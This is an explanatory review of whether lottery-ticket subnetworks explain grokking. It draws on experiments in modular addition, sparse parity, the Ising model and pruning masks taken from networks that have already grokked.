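# Lottery-ticket explanations of grokking: does a small subnetwork, found early, grow to produce generalisation?

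## What are grokking and lottery tickets, and how could one explain the other?

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network first learns to answer every example in its training set correctly while doing no better than chance on examples outside it. Then, often after much more training, its accuracy on the unseen examples climbs to nearly 100%. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in 2022, and there are now several competing explanations. One is based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which was proposed in 2018 to explain why large networks train more easily than small ones. It holds that a large random network is likely to contain, by luck, a small part whose starting weights suit the task. On this account, training picks out such a part early and strengthens it for a long time without visible effect, and accuracy on unseen examples jumps once that part controls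 the output.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The weights start out random. At each training step, gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training examples. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training.

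### Grokking on small tables

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to fill in the blanks in operation tables. A table lists the result of an operation, such as division modulo 97, for every pair of inputs. They trained the network on a random part of the table and tested it on the rest. The network received the numbers as unrelated symbols, so the input didn't show that 5 comes before 6.

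In the most striking run, on division modulo 97 with half the table used for training, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

For a given task, the delay depends on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found it mainly when the training set was close to the minimum the network needed to generalise; with more data, training and test accuracy rose together. When the network trained on roughly 25 to 30% of the entries in a table of permutations, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, while the time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

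Most of the later experiments use addition modulo p or sparse parity. Addition modulo p is ordinary addition that starts again from zero at p, like the hours on a clock. With p = 23, 15 + 12 gives 27, which wraps round to 4. In sparse parity, each input is a row of bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of a few bits whose positions the network has to discover. If there are ten bits and the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9, flipping any one of those three bits flips the answer, while the other seven have no effect. Knowing only two of the three hidden bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the third can still change it.

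Most of these experiments use weight decay, a steady shrinking of all weights during training. The usual setting, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. A weight that nothing else pushes on loses half its size in about 700 steps, so in a long run weights stay large only if the loss keeps pushing them away from zero. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most other adjustments to training. Grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in the million-step run above. But in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) saw no grokking in their set-up without regularisation, the general name for methods, such as weight decay, that favour simpler weights.

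### The lottery ticket procedure

Engineers have long known that they can delete ("prune") most of the weights of a trained network with little loss of accuracy. Training the pruned network from scratch usually went badly, however. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception, by the following procedure:

1. Give the network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
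2. Train it.
3. Remove the smallest of the trained weights. The record of what stays and what goes is a mask, a list with a one for every weight that stays and a zero for every weight that goes.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the saved copy.
5. Train this smaller network by itself.

Repeating the cycle and removing about a fifth of the remaining weights each time gave the smallest networks. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone from its original weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket.

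One of their test networks had 266,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Cut down to 21% of its weights, it reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples outside the training set) 38% sooner than the full network did. Cut down to 3.6%, it still performed about as well as the full network. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew fresh random weights. At the 21% size, the network with its original starting weights reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times faster than the one with fresh weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate. So the particular starting values mattered, not just the wiring.

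The mask comes from a network that has already finished training, so the procedure finds tickets only in hindsight. The existence of a good subnetwork at the start also doesn't imply that ordinary training of the *full* network uses it. Frankle and Carbin separately proposed a stronger, untested conjecture that gradient descent seeks out the well-initialised weights and trains those. The lottery ticket explanation of grokking depends on this conjecture, but most of the evidence for winning tickets bears only on the hypothesis that such subnetworks exist.

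The hypothesis also had to be revised, because on larger image networks, subnetworks reset to their initial weights did no better than random ones. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, got the method to work by "rewinding" the surviving weights to their values from between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training. A follow-up by the same group, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), offers a reason. The group trained two copies of a network from the same weights, feeding them the data in different random orders, and checked whether the error stayed flat along the straight line between the two results. If it did, the remaining randomness of training no longer affected which solution the network reached, apart from small differences. Heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when rewound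 to a point from which they passed this check. The earliest point that worked was initialisation for the small digit network and 5.5% of the way into training for ResNet-50, a large image classifier. So "early" can mean shortly after training begins as well as at initialisation. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling rewound subnetworks "winning tickets", since their weights are no longer a random draw. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, still list efficiency and scalability among the open issues.

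### How a network adds with waves

To investigate whether a small part of a network produces generalisation, we need to know what the generalising computation looks like. This computation is unusually well understood for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs. The network had begun to generalise after about 10,000 passes through the data.

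Picture a clock with a single hand. For a whole number k, the frequency, the network represents the input a as the position of the hand after k·a/p turns, that is, as the pair cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). It represents b in the same way. Multiplying these quantities together, according to the school identity cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, yields the position of a hand that has turned by both amounts. The wrap-around at p needs no extra work, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it was. Finally, for every candidate answer c, the network turns the hand back by c and obtains

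cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p),

which equals 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

A single frequency is enough in principle, but the right answer wins by only a small margin. For 15 + 12 modulo 23 with k = 1, the right answer, 4, scores 1, and its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.963. When the waves for k = 1, 5 and 8 are added together, the right answer scores 3 because all three waves peak there. Elsewhere the waves partly cancel, so the best wrong answers, 1 and 7, score only 1.07. The transformer relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues deleted those five, and improved slightly when they deleted all the others instead.

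The task doesn't favour 14 or 35 over any other frequency, since for a prime p every frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2 would work equally well. The frequencies the network learns vary from one random start to the next, according to a footnote in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the same work. Something about the particular run must therefore determine which frequencies the network learns, so a lottery starts to look like a natural description.

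### Magnitude and phase

Following such a contest inside one neuron takes two numbers per frequency. Write down the neuron's incoming weights for the inputs 0, 1, …, p−1 and read them as a curve. Fourier analysis breaks any such curve into a constant plus a sum of cosines, one for each frequency k from 1 to (p−1)/2:

M cos(2πka/p + φ).

M is the neuron's magnitude at frequency k, the height of the wave. The angle φ is its phase, or how far the wave is shifted sideways.

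For example, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) breaks down one neuron's activity and finds, among other terms, −39 cos(2π·42a/113) − 76 sin(2π·42a/113). A cosine and a sine of the same frequency always add up to one shifted cosine. Here, that cosine has frequency 42, a magnitude of √(39² + 76²) ≈ 85 and a phase of about 117 degrees, or roughly a third of a cycle. The same arithmetic applies to a neuron's weights.

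Phase matters because the layers have to agree. Suppose a neuron receives a and b through waves with the same phase φ, squares their sum, and passes the result on through output weights that form a wave with phase ψ. Squaring creates a product of the two input waves, and that product contains cos(2πk(a+b)/p + 2φ). Multiplying by the output wave then gives, among other terms, one proportional to

cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p + 2φ − ψ).

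This peaks at the right answer when ψ = 2φ. The angle 2φ − ψ is the neuron's phase misalignment. With p = 23 and k = 1, an input phase of 30 degrees and an output phase of 60 fit together perfectly. Change the output phase to 100 degrees and the peak lands between two and three places below the right answer. A neuron can thus have a large magnitude at a useful frequency and still push the output towards wrong answers. (Most real networks use a different non-linear function, the ReLU, which replaces negative sums by zero. It produces a similar product term, only less cleanly.)

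### The idea that training amplifies a weak circuit

In this literature, a circuit is the set of weights and neurons that together carry out one identifiable computation. The idea that a circuit might start weak and grow appeared in several places at about the same time. The *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, was last edited in 2021. Its definition goes further than the original paper by including the claim that training raises the weight on the winning subnetwork and lowers it on the rest. In July 2022, Barak and colleagues argued mathematically in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that something similar happens in sparse parity. Their analysis shows that gradient descent gradually amplifies the correct solution, even though accuracy jumps abruptly, as it would if training found the hidden bits by blind search. Loss and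 error don't reveal this gradual progress.

The most direct link to grokking is the August 2022 post by Nanda and Lieberum, which LessWrong files under the lottery ticket hypothesis. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote it. Its short passage on lottery tickets addresses the more general question of how circuits with several interdependent parts form at all. His example is a pair of components in a language model that together continue repeated sequences of text. Neither is useful without the other, so it seems at first that gradient descent wouldn't produce either one.

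He considers three possible explanations. The first, inspired by lottery tickets, is that a random network already contains faint versions of many circuits, and training reinforces the useful ones. The second is that the weights wander at random until they form a half-working circuit. The third is that one part of the circuit is useful alone and develops first, as a light-sensitive patch presumably came before the eye. He argues that the third can't be complete, because he built a task in which one of the two parts is useless by itself, and the network learned it anyway. He thinks the second is unlikely because so few settings of the weights produce a working circuit, and because in modular addition the circuit develops steadily long before test accuracy changes. He therefore suspects that the first explains most of what happens, though he calls this discussion speculative and possibly quite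 wrong.

The passage does give a reason for the long wait and the sudden end. If the output depends on the *product* of two parts, each part grows at a rate proportional to the size of the other. Suppose both start at 0.01 and grow exponentially to a full size of 1. Halfway through that time, each has reached 0.1, but their product is only 0.01, one per cent of its final value. Nearly all the visible change therefore falls in the second half, although the parts grow at a constant percentage rate throughout. This toy model shows how steady growth can look like a jump, but it leaves out everything else in the network.

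Nanda's favourite evidence that the winning circuit was there from the beginning came from another researcher, Eric Michaud. After training, the vectors with which the network represents the p inputs form a circle along their two main axes. Michaud projected the *untrained* vectors onto those same axes and found something already rather like a circle. This suggests that training built on structure in the starting weights. It is weaker evidence that the winning frequency had a head start, because any random set of vectors contains a faint wave at every frequency, so a rough circle could appear whichever frequency won. In the comments under the post, Nanda conceded that the evidence was fairly weak, and that a ticket present at initialisation is hard to distinguish from one found by chance in the first 200 steps of training.

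Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked why training would strengthen a weak generalising circuit when memorisation already handles the training set. He reasoned that weight decay penalises larger weights, and that the memorising weights can't shrink until a replacement is ready. Nanda replied that the memorising part probably weakens gradually as the generalising circuit grows, though he hadn't looked closely enough to be confident. In the 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues still described gradual amplification, but by their measurements the generalising circuit forms before the sudden rise in test accuracy, which happens while weight decay removes what remains of the memorisation.

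### Three kinds of ticket and three claims

Researchers use "ticket" for several different objects in work on grokking. In the original sense, a ticket is a set of individual weights that a mask selects. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* uses the word this way, and its masks, taken from networks in the generalising phase, shorten the delay before generalisation. A ticket can also be a set of whole neurons, which is the natural unit for sparse parity, where a handful of neurons tuned to the hidden bits might compute the whole answer. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which describes a "lottery ticket mechanism" for Fourier features, the ticket is a frequency inside one neuron. The neuron starts with many frequencies, and one comes to dominate.

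A result about one kind of ticket doesn't necessarily hold for another. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of 56 frequencies in its computation, so its solution was sparse in frequencies. But it was not sparse in neurons, because most of the 512 neurons in the main layer took part, each tuned to a single frequency.

The explanation also bundles together three claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

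**Smallness** is the claim that the generalising part of the network is small. It would be false if removing any substantial share of the neurons or weights always made test accuracy collapse. A small subnetwork that works is evidence of something special only if random subnetworks of the same size do worse, and they do not always do worse. Frankle and colleagues found that VGG-16, another image network, still trained to full accuracy with random masks that kept only about 17% of its weights.

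**Early choice** is the claim that training settles on the winner early. "Early" can mean at initialisation, when the network has fitted its training data, or at any time before test accuracy rises. In the million-step run of Power and colleagues, step 50,000 is only 5% of the way through, but it is about fifty times as many steps as the network needed to fit its training data. Many of these experiments also use the whole training set at every step, which removes the randomness of data order. The starting weights and the training set then determine everything that follows, so the winner is trivially fixed at step zero. The claim is therefore informative only if some simple early measurement, such as a neuron's magnitudes and phases, predicts the winner. It would count against early choice if such predictions did no better than guessing, or if the leaders at the time of fitting were regularly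 overtaken later.

**Amplification** is the claim that the growth of the chosen part causes the late jump in test accuracy. Observing that growth doesn't establish the claim, since the part might grow alongside the real cause. The claim would be weaker if the generalising part reached full strength well before the jump, because something else, such as the removal of memorisation, would then set the timing. It would also be weaker if experimenters could hold that part's growth fixed and the jump still came on schedule. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) give a rival explanation that doesn't involve tickets. They trace the delay to the overall size of the weights, and they could both induce grokking on new kinds of data and eliminate it on the algorithmic tasks. Even if amplification held for modular addition, it could not explain every case of grokking, because Miller, O'Neill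 and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden neurons for a lottery to choose from.

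## Does a small group of neurons take over when a network generalises?

The clearest evidence that the generalising part of a network can be small comes from sparse parity, where one can count the neurons a network needs. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) used the parity task that Barak and colleagues had studied the year before. Each input had 40 bits, and three of them determined the answer. The network had to find the right three, out of 9,880 possible combinations, from 1,000 training examples.

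The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, and its answer was the sign of its single output. Merrill and colleagues trained it in batches of 32 examples, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01. They used the hinge loss, which is zero for an example only when the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1, so correct answers with smaller outputs still change the weights. They trained five networks with different random seeds and training sets, and tested them all on the same 100 examples.

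The networks grokked. Leon (2026) later ran the same task 20 times with nearly the same settings, as a baseline for other experiments in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*. On average, training accuracy reached 100% at epoch 70 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and test accuracy did so at epoch 137. The delay of roughly 2,000 steps is shorter than is typical for modular arithmetic.

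### How to count the neurons that matter

Merrill and colleagues ranked the hidden neurons by the norm of their incoming weights. They then looked for the smallest number k such that the top k neurons, with the rest deleted, give the same answer as the full network on every example in a chosen set. These k neurons are the active subnetwork, so the lottery ticket, if it is one, is a set of whole neurons. Merrill and colleagues call k the network's "effective sparsity", a slightly confusing name because k is low when the network is sparse.

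The criterion is strict because one borderline example can add hundreds of neurons to the count. The ranking also ignores outgoing weights, so the count can include neurons with large incoming weights but almost no effect on the output. A different selection might therefore need fewer neurons. For both reasons, k is an upper limit on the size of the smallest group that would suffice.

The number of neurons in the active subnetwork fell by orders of magnitude just as the networks began to generalise. At the end of training, the active subnetworks of the five networks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons, less than 1% of the hidden layer. The drop can be detected from the training examples alone, although it coincides with a change in test accuracy. Merrill and colleagues attribute the drop to weight decay, which becomes the main influence on the weights once the training error is close to zero.

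"Small" here refers to the number of neurons that decide the answer; the others can still be active. In Leon's 15 slowest configurations to generalise, which include the plain network, almost every hidden neuron still produced some activity. At Leon's settings, even a weight affected only by weight decay shrinks to about one fifteen-thousandth of its original size over a 300-epoch run, which is still well above the cut-off for a dead neuron.

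### Selective growth

Merrill and colleagues then tracked three groups of neurons through training: those that ended up in the active subnetwork, a random control group of the same size, and all the neurons outside the subnetwork. The average norms of the three groups were similar until slightly before test accuracy jumped. Then the norm of the six or eight neurons that ended up in the subnetwork rose rapidly, while the others decayed slowly.

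They also measured how often each group alone gave the same answers as the full network on the test set. Around the transition, the final group came to match the full network's predictions. (This check is slightly coarse with 100 test examples, because a group that differed from the full network on 1% of all inputs would still have about a 37% chance of matching it on all 100.) The pattern was the same with weight decay ten times weaker, and with four hidden bits instead of three.

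The norms of individual neurons changed even more sharply. The neurons that were largest when training accuracy first passed 98% grew a little more and then decayed, while those in the final group were inactive at that stage and later grew rapidly. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between two largely separate subnetworks, a dense one that fits the training data and a sparse one that generalises. As further support, they cite the fact that the rest of the network agreed less with the full network's predictions after grokking. This supports their account less than it appears to, because the full network's test predictions went from chance to correct, so a dense part whose predictions had not changed at all would also have stopped agreeing with it.

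The dense part may also do more than memorise. In a side experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and modular division. Before grokking, the division network got almost nothing right on unseen pairs, while the addition network did better than chance. The addition network's accuracy matched the share of test pairs that appear in the training set with the two numbers swapped, so it had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a well before it learned to add.

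### How eight neurons compute the parity of three bits

Eight is a suggestive number, because three bits have eight possible patterns. A network can devote one neuron to each. The neuron for the pattern (+1, −1, −1), for example, computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 2).

If the bits match the pattern, the sum of the first three terms is 3 and the neuron outputs 1. If any bit doesn't match, that sum is at most 1, the total is negative, and the neuron outputs 0. So exactly one of the eight neurons is active for any input. The output layer gives a weight of +1 to the four neurons whose pattern has a product of +1, and −1 to the other four. The remaining 37 input bits get weights of zero. The resulting rule is a list of complete cases, any one of which determines the answer. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form.

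Six neurons can suffice because some cases can share a neuron. Merrill and colleagues keep the four neurons for the patterns with product +1 and replace the other four with two broader ones. One of these computes

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃ − 9),

which is positive whenever x₃ is +1 and at least one of the other two bits is −1. It covers two of the patterns with product −1, but it is also active for (−1, −1, +1), where the product is +1. The network tolerates this because the neuron dedicated to that pattern has an output weight of +10, while the broad neuron has only −1. The second broad neuron, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃ − 9), does the same job for x₃ = −1.

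| Hidden bits | Correct answer | Output with 8 neurons | Output with 6 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | + | +1 | +10 |
| + + − | − | −1 | −1 |
| + − + | − | −1 | −1 |
| − + + | − | −1 | −1 |
| + − − | + | +1 | +10 − 3 = +7 |
| − + − | + | +1 | +10 |
| − − + | + | +1 | +10 − 3 = +7 |
| − − − | − | −1 | −1 |

The sign is right in every row, but the match between these constructions and the trained networks is based on the counts of 6 and 8, and Merrill and colleagues present it as speculation. They also give a four-neuron network that a reviewer pointed out. It adds the three bits and maps sums of −3, −1, 1 and 3 to outputs of −1, 1, −1 and 1. None of the five trained networks had an active subnetwork that small, so training doesn't simply favour the smallest possible number of neurons.

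Leon's later results loosely fit this picture. He added mechanisms modelled on the brain, such as a threshold that rises when a neuron is active too often, and some variants also cut most of the input connections, which shortened the delay. The variant that generalised fastest ended with about 7.4 active neurons on average, and another fast one with about 7.2, as expected if some runs end with six and others with eight. But one variant averaged 24 and still reached perfect test accuracy. A compact subnetwork is evidently common on this task, though its size depends on how the network is trained.

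### Picking the winners in hindsight

Merrill and colleagues identified the six or eight neurons at the end of training and traced them backwards. Their rule selects the neurons with the largest incoming weights, so the group was bound to pull ahead of the others at some point, and that alone doesn't support a lottery. It is more informative that so few neurons suffice and that they pull ahead so late.

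The final group's late emergence counts against the idea that large initial weights determine which neurons end up in it. If they did, the group should have started with a higher average norm than the random control group, and it didn't. It also didn't lead when the network had just fitted its training data, since other neurons dominated then and later faded.

However, a neuron's norm does not depend on the direction of its weights. A neuron with weights of 0.5 on each of the three hidden bits and zero elsewhere has a norm of 0.87, and so does a useless neuron with the same weights on three irrelevant bits. The winning neurons could therefore have had better-directed weights from the start without this showing in Merrill and colleagues' curves. Barak and colleagues had already shown on sparse parity that hidden progress builds up long before accuracy jumps.

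*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), a later paper, analyses a network that learns parity through a variant of gradient descent. Its proof sorts the neurons at initialisation into a "good" set and a "bad" set, according to the signs of their initial weights. The two sets behave differently during training, but every initial weight is +1 or −1, so all neurons start with the same norm and their initial norms can't reveal which set they belong to. This early division is much less selective than a lottery with six or eight winners. With three hidden bits there are 16 combinations of signs (eight for the incoming weights, times two for the outgoing one), all about equally common, so even a single combination would include around 60 neurons in a layer of 1,000.

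Merrill and colleagues didn't reset their neurons to their initial weights and train them alone, which would show whether they form a winning ticket in the original sense. Their results support the claims that the group of neurons is small and that it grows late in training, but leave open whether anything set these neurons apart at the start.

### Does the growth cause the jump?

Merrill and colleagues think the growth of the final group probably causes it to dominate the output. This is a reasonable guess, but they ran no experiment that delayed the growth or made it happen earlier.

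But the sign of the output depends only on the relative sizes of the neurons' contributions. Suppose that, for a given input, one well-tuned neuron contributes 1 to the output with the correct sign, while 992 others each add or subtract 0.1 at random. The random contributions typically sum to about 3 or −3, which outweighs the correct one. If the tuned neuron's contribution grows tenfold, the output has the correct sign almost every time. If the other contributions shrink tenfold instead, the effect is the same. Both changes happen in these networks, but the growth is fast and the decay is slow, so growth is the more natural explanation for a sudden jump. Slow decay can also produce a fairly sudden jump, though, because an answer flips as soon as the correct contribution outweighs the rest.

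A direct test would be to rerun training from the same seed, hold the norms of the six or eight winning neurons fixed, and see whether test accuracy still jumps at the same point in training. One could also increase their norms early, though this would only help if the neurons already pointed towards the hidden bits.

Other researchers' interventions have been cruder. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the overall weight norm at chosen values, which doesn't isolate particular neurons, and their results for modular addition carried over only partly to parity. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) describes hybrids that combine the weight norm of one training run with the weight direction of another. The grokking delay in these hybrids was only weakly related to the delay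 in the run that supplied the norm. This suggests that weight size doesn't fully explain the delay, although this experiment also changed the network's overall norm rather than the weights of particular neurons.

*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) addresses the question more directly by training a selected group of neurons in isolation. The researchers selected neurons with high synergy, meaning that they carry information together which none of them carries alone, and set all the others to zero. With large initial weights, the group took about as long to grok as the original network. If competition from the other neurons caused the delay, removing them should have shortened it, unless the group was itself large enough to memorise the training data. The paper concludes that the findings indicate a causal link between these groups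 and generalisation, but describes them as preliminary.

### Sparsification in other tasks

Something similar happens in a physics task based on the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of a grid of "spins" that each point up or down. The more neighbouring spins agree, the lower the magnet's energy. In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) trained a network with four hidden layers of 48 neurons to sort 8 × 8 grids into four energy bands. They used 4,000 training grids and made the initial weights seven times larger than usual. The grokking disappeared when they used ordinary initial weights.

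This was a milder case of grokking than parity. Without weight decay, test accuracy stayed at about 55%, far above the 25% that guessing would give. With weight decay, it eventually levelled off at about 83%. Between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, while the network was grokking, many neurons became inactive and the share of weights smaller than 0.01 rose substantially, most of all in the deeper layers. After that, the network's structure changed little. Hutchison and Yevick suggest that the early layers process local detail and the thinned-out later layers process the grid as a whole. With fewer paths through the network, an unfamiliar grid is less likely to activate one that leads to the wrong answer.

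The evidence here is weaker than for parity. The weight counts come from four snapshots, at epochs 0, 10,000, 17,000 and 25,000, so they can't show whether the network became sparser before or after its accuracy rose. Counting small weights also doesn't establish that the large ones are sufficient by themselves. Merrill and colleagues did check this for their neurons.

Hutchison and Yevick's most telling result came from dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Switching off as few as 4% of neurons was enough to suppress the delay before generalisation. At slightly higher rates, training and test accuracy rose together, and the number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant. They attribute this to random deletions preventing a stable subnetwork from forming. If so, the network can learn this task without first shrinking to a small core, and sparsification is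 part of one particular route to generalisation.

The timing of this thinning varies too. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, found that the share of inactive neurons fell quickly while the network memorised, then rose. With stronger weight decay, both the rise and grokking came earlier. They propose using the measure to forecast grokking. But Hutchison and Yevick cite earlier work in which the share of inactive neurons levelled off while test accuracy was still low, and in such a case the thinning can't trigger the jump in accuracy.

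*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) conjectures that networks grok parity because a very sparse network can solve it, and that the same holds for the operation tables of Power and colleagues, but it leaves the question to future work. For modular addition, "sparse" would have to mean sparse in frequencies, since the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed was not sparse in neurons.

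Counting neurons can miss a simple solution. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 200 ReLU neurons on four points of a curve that two neurons could represent. The network fitted the points within about 450 epochs, with its neurons pointing in widely scattered directions. Weight decay kept the fit from becoming exact, and the small remaining error pulled the neurons into tight groups along a few directions, a process called condensation. Meanwhile, the network's curve slowly approached the true one. Neurons that share a direction compute the same feature up to scale, so a hundred small ones can compute the same thing as a single large one. Merrill and colleagues' count could therefore come out high for such a network even though its solution consists of two features. The neurons' contributions shrank until about epoch 16,000 and then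 held nearly steady while their directions kept converging, so the late improvement also didn't depend on a few neurons growing sharply.

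## Does a pruning mask from a generalising network remove the delay?

Merrill and colleagues never retrained their winning neurons from the initial weights. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Gouki Minegishi, Yusuke Iwasawa and Yutaka Matsuo ran this kind of test on modular addition, using individual weights instead of whole neurons. They took a mask from a network that had already grokked, applied it to the same network's initial weights, and trained only the weights that the mask kept. The delay almost disappeared. They conclude that the delay is the time training takes to find a good subnetwork, and that shrinking weights alone can't explain the late generalisation.

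The work appeared as a preprint in 2023, and the final version, published in 2025, added more controls. The result seems solid, but it is weaker evidence for the lottery-ticket explanation than it first appears, because the mask comes from a network that already generalises.

### How to make a grokked ticket

The main task is addition modulo 67. The data set has 2,211 pairs, which is the number of ways to pick two different numbers out of 67 when order doesn't matter. The network trains on 40% of them, or about 884.

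The choice of pairs matters because this network gives the same output for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. It turns each number into a list of 500 values and adds the two lists before doing anything else. An earlier version of the paper gives the data set size as 4,489, which counts every pair in both orders. About 40% of the test questions would then appear in the training set with the numbers swapped, and the network would get those right by memorising.

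The combined list feeds 48 ReLU neurons, and two more weight matrices turn their output into a score for each possible answer. If the output side has the same dimensions as the input side, the network has 115,000 weights. The learning rate and weight decay have their usual settings. In one run that Minegishi and colleagues describe, training accuracy rose almost at once, while test accuracy began its main rise around epoch 10,000 and reached 100% around epoch 25,000.

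They measure the delay by dividing the time test accuracy takes to reach 95% by the time training accuracy takes to do so. A ratio of 1 means no delay, and a ratio of 20 means that generalising took 20 times as long as fitting.

To make what they call a grokked ticket, they train the network until it generalises fully, delete the 60% of its weights closest to zero, and reset the other 40% to their initial values. This is Frankle and Carbin's procedure with one round of pruning instead of several.

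When they trained this ticket, its test accuracy rose at nearly the same time as the full network's *training* accuracy had. By epoch 2,000, its neurons already had wave-shaped weights like the full network's at epoch 30,000, while the full network had no clear waves yet. The speed-up held for three random seeds. Grokked tickets also shortened the delay in a one-layer transformer, on other modular operations, and on polynomial regression, sparse parity and handwritten digits.

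Removing 70% of the weights worked best, and removing 90% failed. These results are weak evidence about whether the generalising part is small, because the default ticket keeps about 46,000 weights, which is plenty for memorising the 884 training examples. Pruning in one large cut is also cruder than pruning in rounds, which gave Frankle and Carbin their smallest tickets, so the failure at 90% doesn't show that the network needs more than a tenth of its weights.

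### Do smaller starting weights explain the result?

Deleting 60% of the weights lowers the weight norm, and a rival explanation traces the whole delay to weights that are too large. So Minegishi and colleagues built two control networks that kept every weight but began with the same norm as the ticket. They multiplied all the starting weights by

r = (norm of the masked starting weights) / (norm of all the starting weights).

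One control uses the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and the other uses the L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values). If the mask were independent of the weights' initial sizes, r would be about √0.4 ≈ 0.63 for the L2 norm and 0.4 for the L1 norm. The real mask probably tends to keep weights that started out large, which would make both values somewhat higher.

Both controls still grokked late, as their smaller starting weights shortened the delay only slightly. The ticket had the same initial norm but generalised almost immediately, so smaller starting weights alone cannot explain its faster generalisation.

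The controls match the ticket's norm at initialisation but not throughout training, so they don't rule out the weight norm as the cause of the delay. In the detailed run, the full network's norm rose sharply during the first 5,000 epochs and then fell until about epoch 25,000, so its norm at the time of grokking differed from its initial norm. The L2 norms of the ticket and the controls also fell as their test accuracy rose, and they all ended at similar values. The ticket could therefore generalise sooner because it reaches the right norm sooner. Separating this explanation from the lottery-ticket one would require holding the norm fixed throughout training, as Truong and colleagues later did with whole networks.

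The final L1 norms did differ, and Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the weights in the subnetwork grow stronger. But the mask itself accounts for some of the difference. For example, four weights of 0.5 have an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 2, while a single weight of 1 with three zeros has the same L2 norm but an L1 norm of only 1. A network with 60% of its weights fixed at zero will therefore tend to have a lower L1 norm than a full network with the same L2 norm, whether or not the remaining weights form a useful subnetwork.

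Their experiment without weight decay is harder to explain by weight norm. They tried increasingly high pruning rates, and at 0.81 the ticket reached perfect test accuracy without weight decay. They conclude that weight decay helps the network find a good structure and is unnecessary once it has one. If so, weight decay contributes to grokking by selecting weights, and the falling norm is a side effect.

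There are two reasons for caution. First, a ticket that keeps 19% of the weights also starts with a much lower norm, perhaps 44% of the original by the same rough calculation, so it may not need weight decay to bring the norm down. The right comparison would be a full network scaled to that norm and trained without weight decay. Second, the finding didn't carry over to the transformer. According to the preprint, transformer tickets trained without weight decay stayed near chance when the pruning rate was 0.5 or less, did badly at 0.9, and didn't generalise fully at any rate in between. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to the differences between the architectures, and suggest that better pruning methods might find better tickets.

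### Would any sparse network do?

Perhaps a network with fewer connections finds it harder to memorise and so generalises earlier, whichever connections it keeps. To test this, Minegishi and colleagues pruned the same starting weights at the same rate in four other ways. One was random. The other three give each weight a score before training starts and keep the weights that score highest:

- SNIP scores a weight by how much the training loss would change if the weight were absent.
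- GraSP estimates how removing a weight would affect the gradient, and with it the speed of learning.
- SynFlow ignores the data and adds up the strength of all the paths through the network that use the weight.

All three scoring methods did worse than the unpruned network, and some did worse than random pruning. A bad mask can evidently lengthen the delay, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the grokked ticket's success.

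These four masks are weak baselines, however, because they are made before training starts, while the grokked ticket's mask comes from a completed, successful run. Minegishi and colleagues note in their preprint that methods that prune before training still perform worse than those that prune after it. A better test of sparsity would shuffle the grokked mask at random within each layer, which would keep the number of connections in each layer the same and change only their arrangement.

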